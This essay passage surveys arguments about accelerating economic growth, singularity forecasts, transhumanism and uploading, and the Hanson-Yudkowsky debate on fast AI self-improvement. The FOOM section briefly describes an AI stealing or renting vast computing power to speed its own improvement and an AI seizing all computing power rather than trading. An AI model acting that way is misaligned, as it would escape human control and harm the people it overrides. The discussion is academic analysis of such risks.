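| Output under hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times |
| Output under farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 250 times |
| Output under industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 times |

Hanson's model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best single hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. His model fits better partly because it has more adjustable parameters. Hanson allowed each new mode to replace the old one suddenly or gradually, and found that farming displaced hunting quite suddenly, while industry and farming helped each other grow. As a result, the transition to industry is so slow in his model that industry overtakes farming only in 2020.

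He then asked what another transition would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives a world economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He did not claim that such a transition must come, and accepted that the economy might be approaching its limits. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later statement of the theory on Overcoming Bias, he expected the change within a century or so. He expected it to take less than five years and leave an economy that doubles every month or faster.

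Three ratios are very little to extrapolate from, and one of them compares brains with economic output. His method also predicts dates poorly. If the industrial mode had ended after as much growth as the hunting or farming mode did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

The doubling time for industry is partly a forecast. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson, in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, predicted that the doubling time would gradually fall towards six. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay that lists successive doublings of world output since AD 0, shows that growth has instead slowed since 1975. The first doubling took 1,000 years and the next four took 600, 200, 100 and 40. The one that ended in 1975 took only 15, but the next took 20, and the one after that was taking longer still.

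### How far to trust the early numbers

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built on both Kremer and Hanson in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He returned to the single curve but added chance. Earlier researchers had usually drawn a smooth curve and treated each point's distance from it as an isolated error. In Roodman's model, the effects of chance accumulate, so a plague or an unusually inventive century changes the starting point for everything that follows. When he fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, the median predicted date for infinite output was 2047.

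Roodman took this as evidence that the world economy is less stable than it looks, and that rapid acceleration and collapse are both real possibilities. The recent slowdown counts against his curve. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen very far behind the long-run trend. Roodman replied that earlier slowdowns had ended in bursts of innovation such as the Enlightenment, and that nobody can be sure whether this one is different.

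Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubted that there was a long-run hyperbolic trend to return to. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), he argues that the data for ancient times are too unreliable to show steady acceleration, and that much of the apparent trend comes from one event, the Industrial Revolution. Slow growth followed by a sudden jump to fast growth would produce similar data.

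Much depends on the old population estimates. Kremer used a world population of 170 million in AD 1 and 265 million in AD 1000, which gives slow growth over the millennium. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* puts the AD 1 population at about 300 million. If that estimate and Kremer's figure for AD 1000 are both right, the population shrank. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to a verbal argument.

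Yakovenko's results also support Garfinkel on one point. In Yakovenko's data, population grew exponentially until about 3000 BC and slightly faster than exponentially until about 1700, when the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled. He attributes this change to industry and fossil fuels. A single hyperbola fits only the three centuries after the change.

The dates people have drawn from these curves are no more reliable than the data. Different fits reach infinity in 2004, 2005, 2026, 2030, 2047 and 2052. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) concludes that the statistical error is too large to estimate such a date with any confidence. Von Foerster's group had calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his time, could have estimated a date within 300 years of theirs.

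The acceleration is still real. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than a thousandth of a percent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.07% a year between AD 1 and 1600, and by 2% a year in the 1960s. Errors in the ancient figures can't explain a difference that large. The disagreement is about the cause. If growth followed one curve, each advance brought the next one closer, and progress sped up by itself. If it came in steps, the world had to discover farming and then industry, and a third step would need a discovery of similar importance. Superintelligence might be that discovery, but we couldn't use the earlier steps to predict when it would arrive.

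### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil extended the claim beyond population and output. In a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to create the next, so the pace keeps increasing. He thought the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate.

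Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart of milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It begins with the origin of life and runs through the first mammals, language, writing and printing to the computer. One axis shows how long ago each event happened and the other how long it took for the next to arrive. Both are logarithmic, so each step represents a tenfold change. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking from billions of years to a few decades. To answer the charge that he had chosen convenient events, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists from different sources, and they followed much the same line.

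Most of the lists came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled them for a 2002 paper. Modis became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. He thought the data were weak because there is no agreed measure of a milestone's importance. Someone who counts the first stone tools as one event and the telephone, radio and television as three will find acceleration whether it happened or not. Using many lists removes the quirks of any one author, but all the authors were modern people looking back from the same point in history.

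People also remember recent events in finer detail. Someone asked to list the turning points of their life might mention a conversation last week, a new job last year, a marriage ten years ago and their birth. On a chart like Kurzweil's, this life would appear to be accelerating towards a singularity in the present. If a historian picks events from 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago, the gaps are 900, 90 and 9 years, and the points form a straight line on the chart. A historian in 1500 who chose events in the same way would have got the same line, ending in 1500. Kevin Kelly, who helped to found the magazine *Wired*, similarly argued in 2006 that the singularity would always appear to be near because the chart measures time backwards from the present.

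This problem undermines the chart but doesn't prove that the pace was constant. Kremer's population figures don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones, and they also show acceleration.

Modis also argued that growth in nature follows an S-curve, and that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of one for an endless exponential. The two are hard to tell apart at first. On a standard S-curve, a quantity at 1% of its ceiling is only 1% below the exponential it started on, and a quantity at 10% is only 10% below. Kurzweil answered that a new S-curve begins when the old one flattens, as when transistors took over from vacuum tubes. That has often been true of computing, but past replacements don't guarantee another, and world population has so far had no second curve.

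In a 2021 article, Modis tested the trend against what had happened since. Kurzweil's kind of exponential implied about five new milestones in the previous twenty years, comparable with the internet, nuclear energy or the discovery of DNA's structure. Modis found none. His test depends on somebody's judgement of what counts as a milestone, a difficulty he had identified himself. People may also take decades to recognise a milestone, although five would be a lot to overlook.

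### The man from 1750

Urban uses a thought experiment to try to measure leaps by their effect on a person. He suggests that the shock might kill a man brought from 1750 to 2015. A person brought from 1500 to 1750 wouldn't be shocked as badly, because he would find 1750 surprising but mostly familiar. The visitor to 1750 would have to come from about 12,000 BC, before farming and cities. To find someone who would be as shocked by the world of 12,000 BC, Urban thinks one would have to go back more than 100,000 years, to people without fire or language.

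The time needed for a fatal shock falls from over 100,000 years to about 14,000, and then to 265. Economic history supports the last part of this sequence. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) notes that living standards barely rose for thousands of years and then increased dramatically in less than two centuries. For a farm labourer, the centuries before 1750 were much more alike than those after it.

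The argument works only if the interval keeps shrinking after 1750. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon found that American life changed most between 1870 and 1970. An American woman in 1870 probably carried water into the house and dirty water out, cooked over a fire she had to feed, and lit the room with a flame. She could travel no faster than a train. If she visited 1970, she would find electric light, a flush toilet, a refrigerator, a car outside and men on the Moon on television. An infected scratch that might have killed her child in 1870 could be treated with an antibiotic.

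A woman brought from 1970 to 2026 would find the same rooms, pipes and sockets in a house, and most of the kitchen would be familiar. Cars are safer, but they drive on the same roads. Airliners fly no faster than they did in 1970. The phone would astonish her, particularly when it answered her questions aloud. She would have a lot to learn but would know what kind of world she was in.

Gordon's productivity figures show the same pattern. Economists use the growth in output that extra labour and equipment can't explain as a rough guide to innovation. In the United States this growth averaged about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970, and about a third of that from 1970 to 2014. Critics reply that such figures leave out the value of free services such as online search and maps. Gordon answers that the figures for the earlier period left out even more, because they included little of the value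 of electric light or of the survival of children who would once have died.

If Gordon is right, the changes in the 100 years to 1970 were enough to cause a severe shock, but those in the 56 years since have not been. By Kurzweil's estimate, which Urban adopts, the years from 2000 to 2014 brought as much progress as the whole twentieth century, and another century's worth was due by 2021. But no change in Americans' daily lives between 2000 and 2021 compares with getting running water, electricity, cars and antibiotics.

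The evidence covers only one rich country. Someone from a Chinese village in 1970 would be far more shocked by that village today than someone from Ohio in 1970 would be by Ohio. But much of what would surprise the villager already existed in America in 1970, so this is mainly the spread of an earlier leap. Gordon's record also can't rule out a new leap. In 1750, shortly before the Industrial Revolution, a historian could have correctly reported centuries of modest change.

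### Is a species the right unit?

In Urban's examples of leaps by the most advanced species on a planet, the people who began farming, the man from 1750 and his hosts in 2015 all belonged to the same species and had similar brains. Most of the change came from what people knew, how many there were and how well they could learn from one another.

In Kremer's theory, technology advances within a population whose members can share inventions, not across a species as a whole. A species may contain several such populations, some advancing and others regressing. Tasmanians were as human as anybody in Europe or China, yet after the sea isolated them they lost some skills, including the making of bone tools, because a few thousand people couldn't support the technology that hundreds of millions could.

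The step from ape to human is the only leap in Urban's comparison that clearly needed a change of species, and it belongs to a separate argument about what small differences between brains can do. Farming and industry instead show what happens when people with much the same minds as before find better ways to feed themselves, make things and exchange ideas.

The history of farming and industry is relevant if AI systems mainly add millions of capable researchers to that population, but most of the record in this debate is of very little use if superintelligence is more like the arrival of a new species. Urban bases his trend largely on leaps within one species and uses it to predict something more like the arrival of another.

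## 1998 to 2010: would human beings become something else?

A new species could also come from people who changed their own bodies and minds. Transhumanists, who think applied science can and should improve human nature, had been forming a loose movement since the 1980s. Bostrom and another philosopher, David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight policy intellectuals which idea would most threaten humanity's welfare if people embraced it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, then a member of the US President's Council on Bioethics, chose transhumanism, as Bostrom recounts in *Transhumanism* (2004).

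Both men expected that technology would be able to change human nature. They disagreed about whether people should let it.

### Is there a human nature to change?

The philosopher of biology David Hull thought humans had no fixed nature to lose. His *On Human Nature* (1986) argues that a species can evolve by natural selection only if its members vary, so it is very unlikely that any set of unchanging traits defines *Homo sapiens*. If all living humans share some trait, that is largely an accident of evolution, and basing ethics on it means basing ethics on historical chance.

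Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, accepts that this defeats the essentialist idea of human nature, as a set of properties that every human must have and that together make something a human. But he defends a looser idea, that human nature is the set of properties that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. He compares it to the description of a bird in a field guide. Human nature in this sense includes walking on two legs, the capacity to speak, and fear at an unexpected noise. A person who can't speak is still human, and other animals may also fear noises. The belief that water is wet isn't part of human nature, though nearly everyone holds it, because people learn it for themselves.

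On Machery's account human nature can change, but only if most people change. A few thousand enhanced people among eight billion would leave it as it was. If we read his definition strictly, it also has the odd result that technology could remove traits from human nature but never add one. If everyone had an implant that gave them perfect memory, perfect memory would be typical of humans, but it wouldn't be part of human nature because it didn't come from evolution. How common a trait is matters much more than where it came from when we ask whether future people would be recognisable.

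### The case for becoming posthuman

Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns led him to expect the singularity in 2045, thought people would merge with their machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* he describes microscopic robots that enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect it to outside computers. The non-biological part of a person's thinking then grows until it makes up nearly all of it. Kurzweil still calls the result human, because he thinks humans are defined by trying to go beyond their limits. By that definition, people could change in any way and remain human as long as they kept trying to go further.

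Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, is more exact. He lists three general capacities:

- healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive
- cognition, which includes memory, reasoning and the ability to appreciate things like music and humour
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people

A posthuman has at least one of these to a degree that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology.

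Since one posthuman capacity is enough to make someone posthuman, the word covers very different people. A woman of 170 with the health of a thirty-year-old and an ordinary mind would be posthuman, but her neighbours would still understand her. Bostrom imagines someone of the same age who has changed much more. This person speaks a language descended from English that can express thoughts no unenhanced human could have, and listens to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad background music.

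Bostrom argues that people already want more of all three capacities. In one survey he cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older. But 64% said that living to 100 would be worth eating carefully, exercising regularly and avoiding smoking, alcohol and stress. He suspects that many people who turn down a longer life are picturing a longer period of illness.

He also argues that posthuman capacities would make possible far more kinds of life than human ones do, and that it would be surprising if the small set we know already contained all the best ones. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A sage who has climbed the ridge reports plains, forests and a sea beyond it, and the tribe can reasonably suppose that so much land holds something valuable.

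Such a large range of possible lives probably also includes bad ones, and Bostrom concedes that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The argument makes it likely that very good posthuman lives are possible, but it doesn't establish how likely people are to end up with one.

### Fukuyama and the basis of equal rights

Fukuyama's main objection is political. In a talk on his book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he recalls Thomas Jefferson's remark that nature has not made some people with saddles on their backs and others booted and spurred to ride them. He argues that democracies extended rights to women and black people as they realised that the supposed natural differences did not exist. In his view, such differences would become real if rich parents could buy genetic advantages for their children.

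Fukuyama calls the basis of equal rights Factor X, an essential human quality that deserves a minimum of respect. *The Representation of Fukuyama's Pathways to a Posthuman Future* (Kashi and Jannessari Ladani, 2017) lists his components of Factor X, including moral choice, reason, language, sociability, consciousness and emotion. Fukuyama gives particular weight to the full range of human emotions because they produce people's goals and therefore their values.

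Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, adds that our good traits depend on our bad ones. Without aggression we couldn't defend ourselves, and without jealousy we would never feel love. Altering one trait therefore alters others, with results that nobody can foresee. In These Times' *All Too Human* replies that if the genome is that complicated, genetic engineers won't get far with traits like memory or competitiveness, so there is less to fear. This is a good answer to fears of a well-designed master race, but clumsy engineers could still do a lot of damage.

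*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) answers the political objection that enhanced people would oppress the unenhanced. Bostrom argues that peaceful societies already contain people of very unequal ability, and that their laws protect the weak. The tallest 90% of the population could band together and enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. Western societies have also given full moral status to more and more people without taking it from anyone else. He expects a continuous range of enhanced and unenhanced people rather than two hostile species.

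Present inequalities are small, though, compared with those he hopes for. The strongest man alive has to sleep, and a few weaker people could overpower him. Bostrom considers a being that could take over the planet, and says its creator would be obliged to make sure it was humane. That answer is much less comfortable than the one about tall people, because everyone's safety would depend on the creator succeeding.

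The two disagree most deeply about whether equal rights require similar abilities. Fukuyama thinks they do, and Hull had asked why we must all be essentially the same to have human rights. In an interview about AI and posthumans, Joseph Walker asked Fukuyama whether he would have denied rights to Neanderthals. Walker reports in *AGI and the Recommencement of History* that Fukuyama said they posed "a real problem". He would protect them from cruelty, but if they never developed past the mental age of seven, he saw a strong case against giving them the full set of rights. If lesser ability can justify fewer rights for Neanderthals, it's hard to see why posthumans couldn't use the same argument against us.

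The Vatican avoids this difficulty by separating a person's worth from what they can do. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, describes intelligence as one faculty of a whole person who has a body, lives in relationships and seeks the truth. Human dignity, on this view, comes from being created in the image of God and doesn't depend on skills or achievements. A newborn has full dignity, and a machine that outperformed everyone at every intellectual task wouldn't gain dignity or reduce anyone else's. People who don't share the belief about creation need another reason to accept this, but many already think that a baby's rights don't depend on its intelligence.

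### Who is the author of a life?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a different objection in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003). He argued that people need to see their lives as their own work. Someone who learned that her parents had selected her genes might feel that part of her life was their work instead. It could also damage their relationship as equals, since she could never select their genes.

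Bostrom replies that a person whose genes were chosen would have as much choice about how to live as if chance had selected them, and perhaps more, because health and intelligence make more ways of life possible than they rule out. He notes that critics in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological harm to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation.

He is right about the number of choices, but Habermas also worried about who makes them. A child can argue with a parent who pushes her towards music and can later give up the violin, but she can't argue with a decision made before she was born. The comparison with in vitro fertilisation doesn't help much here, because parents who used it had not designed their children's talents. Still, the objection applies only to people who change others, so it gives an adult no reason to refuse an implant.

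The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar does object to adults changing themselves. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which raises people's abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He argues that some experiences are valuable to us because of the kind of beings we are, and that radically enhanced people might no longer care about them. For example, a father might spend his evenings playing word games with his daughter. If his abilities came to exceed hers by as much as hers exceed a hamster's, he might still be kind to her, but he would probably not enjoy the games.

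Bostrom also considers an argument of this type, that becoming posthuman would be no better for a human than growing into a rhododendron would be for a clover. His best reply is that children already go through something similar. An adult has far greater abilities than a baby, has lost interest in most of what delighted the baby and remembers none of it, yet we'd think it a misfortune for a child not to grow up. He argues that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would think it a misfortune for anyone not to become one.

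That makes it hard to reject every great change on principle. But children have parents who know what adulthood is like and peers who are making the same change, and the first posthumans would have neither.

### Would an upload be conscious, and would it be you?

Uploading means scanning a brain in enough detail to run its workings on a computer. It is the most radical change in this debate, because it replaces the whole body. Chalmers discussed it at length in his 2010 paper on the singularity, asking whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

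To answer the first question, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts. Each part receives and sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces, so the person behaves as before and insists that nothing has changed. If the brain is no longer conscious once the last neuron is gone, consciousness either vanished at a single step or faded along the way. It's hard to believe that one neuron out of 86 billion could make all the difference. If consciousness faded, then at some stage the person would say that a tomato looks bright red, and think and remember normally, but experience only a faint pink. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout.

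People can be wrong about their experience. Some patients blinded by brain damage sincerely insist that they can see. Chalmers can reply that these patients have impaired thinking, while the person with electronic neurons does not. A harder objection comes from integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how the physical parts of a system affect one another. Its supporters can accept that electronic neurons wired like a brain would be conscious, but they deny that a simulation of the same brain on an ordinary computer would be.

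Identity is a harder question, because two good arguments conflict. Suppose a machine scans Dave without harming him and starts running a copy. Dave is still sitting in his chair, so the copy must be somebody else, however vividly it remembers his childhood. If the scan had killed him, the copy would have been no different, and it's hard to see how Dave's death could turn it into Dave.

Now suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with electronics each month. He survives the first month, and no later month seems different enough to end his life, so after 100 months he should still be there, with an entirely electronic brain. But the scanner could produce the same machine. Chalmers was happy to upload himself gradually if he had to choose between that and an ageing biological body, but he was much less sure about the sudden method.

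The gradual argument doesn't prove that Dave survives, because small changes can add up to a large one, just as a man who loses one hair at a time can end up bald. The philosopher Derek Parfit would have said that whether Dave survives is the wrong question. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he argued that what matters is whether someone in the future has your memories, character and plans, even if that person is not strictly you.

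Bostrom thinks that whether a person survives the change depends partly on how it happens. In his view, the case for survival is strongest if people choose each step freely, change slowly, keep their memories and relationships, and can still use their old abilities.

Agar calls the practical lesson of this doubt Searle's Wager, after John Searle, a philosopher who denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. If Searle is right, uploading kills the person who does it. If he is wrong, someone who stays biological loses much less than that, especially if medicine can keep them healthy for a very long time. The wager is persuasive for a healthy person but much weaker for someone with a month to live.

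### Human minds in an inhuman economy

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumes that uploading works and asks what would happen next. An em, short for emulation, is a software copy of a particular person's brain. Employers would mostly want copies of the best workers, so almost all ems would descend from perhaps a thousand people or fewer. A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as we do. Because anyone could copy a good worker, wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running an em. The economy would double every month or so. An em with a busy afternoon might make several copies of itself, each of which would finish a task and then end or retire.

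The ems would still have human minds. They would fall in love, gossip, worry about their reputations and get bored in meetings. Ordinary humans would live on their investments, away from the em cities. For them, the whole era might last only a year or two.

In Hanson's world, the human condition changes enormously while each mind remains much as it was. A visitor from today could chat easily with an em about its colleagues but would struggle with its plan to stop existing at five o'clock. Human nature in Machery's sense might still shift, because copies of a thousand exceptionally hard-working people would outnumber everyone else. Hanson also assumed that uploading would arrive before other kinds of AI could do most human work. By 2026 this looked unlikely, because AI not copied from brains was far ahead of uploading.

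### Judging a change before making it

If Hanson is wrong and minds do change, people may be unable to judge the result in advance. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* points out that chimpanzees can't understand what it is like to be human, and that we may be just as unable to imagine the life of a radically enhanced person. A critic in The New Atlantis (2009) concludes that if the posthuman world is as far beyond us as ours is beyond bacteria, probably nobody now alive would recognise it as better.

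The philosopher L. A. Paul examined this problem closely in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose you could become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say that it's wonderful and that you can't understand until you try. Paul argues that you can't make this choice in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one you'd prefer. You don't know what being a vampire is like, and becoming one would change what you want. Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the matter, because they now have a vampire's preferences. Paul's everyday example is having a first child.

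Bostrom's tribe is in a better position than we are, because its sage was still the same man when he came back to describe the land beyond the ridge. Someone who came back from a posthuman life would either have posthuman tastes or have lost the abilities needed to remember it properly.

We can still make some judgements if Paul's argument is right. We know that constant pain would be bad for almost any being that could feel it, and that curing dementia would be good. People could also change in small steps and reverse the ones they disliked, though after enough steps they would be deciding whether to go back with different tastes from those they started with. Paul suggests that we can reasonably choose such an experience to find out what it is like and who we would become. That may be a good enough reason for one person to become a vampire, but it's a much worse reason to change a whole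 species, because most of its members would be living with the results of someone else's curiosity.

"Unrecognisable" in this debate therefore means something narrower than in Urban's story of the man from 1750. An unenhanced person might learn every fact about posthuman life and still not know what it was like, whereas the man from 1750 was bewildered by machines and customs that he could have learned about.

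### How far the technology has got

Human genetic engineering has barely begun. Walker counted three children born from gene-edited embryos, all in China, two in 2018 and one in 2019. Fukuyama was still sure that more would follow, because he thought the path was obvious for somebody with money and ambition.

Uploading requires at least a map of the brain's wiring. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In 2025 another team mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which contain about 166,000 neurons. The same year, the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing more than 500 million connections. A human brain is about a million times that volume.

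The number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled roughly every four years between the worm and the male fly. At that pace, mapping all 86 billion human neurons would take about another 80 years. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and AI is already speeding up the slow work of tracing neurons through millions of images. An intelligence explosion could greatly shorten the wait.

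A map also falls short of a working brain because it shows which neurons connect, but not everything about how strongly they affect one another or how those effects change as the animal learns. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the FlyWire map to build a simple computer model of more than 125,000 fly neurons, and it correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and trigger feeding. That is impressive for a model that treats every neuron as nearly identical, but it is far from reproducing a fly that can learn and find its way home. Nearly forty years after the worm map, nobody had convincingly reproduced the worm's full behaviour.

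Brain implants have advanced further, because they leave the brain in place. More than a million cochlear implants have given deaf people some hearing. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man who could no longer speak clearly because of motor neurone disease. They said he was producing sentences through 256 electrodes in his brain, with about 97% of the words correct. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Its patients control computers by thought through a device with 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain.

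These devices restore abilities lost to illness or injury. A Neuralink patient can move a cursor about as well as a healthy person can with a mouse, but to be posthuman in Bostrom's sense, the patient would need to do something far better than any healthy person can.

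## 2008 to 2013: what the step from ape to human shows

Minds far more capable than their predecessors have appeared once before, without implants. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago. Woods and Hare write in *Out of Our Minds* that something then happened to human brains that allowed people to cooperate, accumulate knowledge quickly and colonise almost all of the planet. The biological change looks modest, since the two species still share about 95% of their DNA and their brains have the same main parts.

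The step from ape to human is the best precedent for Urban's claim. If a modest change to an ape's brain gave humans control of the planet, a modest improvement to an AI system might have a similar effect. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects those posts.

### One system or a whole economy

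Yudkowsky predicted that AI would at some point improve fast and locally, which he called "AI go FOOM". He used "fast" to mean within weeks or hours, according to the definition quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, and "locally" to mean that one system would leave everything else far behind.

Yudkowsky's main reason was that the process doing the improving has so far stayed almost the same. Cats did nothing to improve the natural selection that produced them, and people invented science and computers with much the same brains as the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve the process itself. Yudkowsky expected such a system either to run out of improvements quickly or to accelerate sharply. Steady progress would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely.

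That assumes the system depends mainly on itself. Bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad describes could hold it to a moderate speed without any coincidence.

Yudkowsky also explained how a small project could pull ahead. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make its planned changes, but then rents or steals ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, the changes take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement to its code runs on all the new hardware.

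According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop more like farming or industry, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools in secret, using each to improve the others, until it can take over most of the world's industries. He argued that few investors would believe the plan.

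Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. The team had a large head start with the most powerful invention of the century and used its own tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights aren't enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

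Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse is nothing like a larger prefrontal cortex. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers a little but left their brains as they were. This is a good reason not to treat Engelbart's work as a failed intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that improving an AI's "brain" would take fewer small insights than improving a computer.

Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the thinking process matter most, the arrival of humans should have accelerated growth far more than farming or industry did. In Hanson's growth model, the three accelerations were similar in size, but the test is rough because the model mixes brain and output data.

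### What chimpanzees could not copy

Hanson's most important reply was that chimpanzees had no way to acquire a mutation that improved a human ancestor's brain, because genes rarely cross between species. The improvement could spread only if humans spread. But people can copy each other's inventions, so the first farmers and the first industrialists gained much less over their neighbours than humans gained over chimpanzees. Hanson asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from spreading to everyone else in the same way.

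Yudkowsky thought AI systems were unlikely to trade improvements with one another. Even if they did, he argued, people couldn't join in, because nobody can install a better algorithm in their own cortex. A reader in the discussion *How is this not a surface analogy?* also suggested that innovations might spread between AIs but not to humans.

Hanson's argument is therefore a reason to think it less likely that one machine would dominate all the others, but it gives no reason to think people would keep up with machines in general. He asked why AIs that were ahead would go to war with people when they could trade with them. Another reader answered that an AI might gain more by seizing all the computing power than by trading for it. Comparing humans with apes can't settle this disagreement, because chimpanzees had almost nothing to trade.

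### How much further improvement each improvement buys

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated his question about returns with the first artificial nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of new fissions each fission causes is called *k*.

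For AI, *k* would be the number of further improvements of the same size that each improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.9, the first improvement leads to 0.9 of another, then 0.81, then 0.73, and the total approaches 10. For any *k* below 1, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), so at 0.99 it is 100. At 1 or above, the total has no limit. A small increase in *k* therefore has very little effect on the total unless *k* is near 1, where the effect is enormous.

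Yudkowsky described three possible worlds:

- With *k* below 1, the intelligence explosion fizzles. Better AI designers soon run out of improvements worth making, and life continues mostly as before.
- With *k* slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- With *k* far above 1 and very short delays, one system races ahead of everything else.

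Delays matter as much as *k*. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level took two minutes to double because a few of the neutrons arrived late. Without late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. Likewise, an AI that improves itself by 0.1% an hour would be about 6,300 times better after a year, so it would gain far more by editing its code than by waiting a year for a new chip factory that made it 100 times better.

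Nobody knew *k* for AI, so Yudkowsky looked for evidence in hominids, the human branch of the ape family. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that saved the energy. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used.

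He also argued that if each improvement had been much harder than the last, other species would nearly have caught up with humans. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has far better poisons than all the rest. But humans did have close competitors until about 40,000 years ago. Neanderthals made tools and used fire, and they disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory. Our present lead over every other species is partly due to their disappearance.

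The argument about brain size is stronger, but it measures success in surviving and having children. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a slightly wittier man might have many more children without being much better at designing anything. Neanderthal brains may also have been larger than ours, so growth in brain size seems to have stopped being an advantage at some point, perhaps because babies with larger heads are harder to deliver. No hominid ever redesigned its own brain, so the record can at most show that improvements remained available up to the human level. We can't use it to work out *k* for a machine that redesigns itself.

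### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared the intelligence of individual humans and apes by giving the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They chose children too young to have had any schooling. This was the largest sample of great apes anyone had tested in this way, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*.

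The 16 tasks were either physical or social. The physical ones tested whether participants could track a hidden reward, judge which of two amounts was larger or work out which tool would reach some food. The social ones tested whether they could copy a solution, follow somebody's gaze or understand a pointing finger. *Thinking as a Hobby* (2008), a blog that described the study, explains that if humans simply had more general intelligence, they should have been ahead by a similar amount on every kind of task.

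| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks involving objects but about twice as well on social tasks. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans evolved special abilities for learning from others, which help them learn everything else.

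Later results make the tie on physical tasks less impressive. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) found in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. A test that can't separate a chimpanzee from a macaque may also miss real differences between a chimpanzee and a child. Also, many of the chimpanzees were adults, while the children would go on developing for another fifteen years or more.

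The gap on social tasks may also be narrower than it looked. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where a person wrongly believed an object was, although the chimpanzees knew it had gone. The study is still good evidence that humans have an unusual ability to learn from others very early in life, but it doesn't show that human adults are no better than chimpanzees at working things out alone.

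### A larger primate brain

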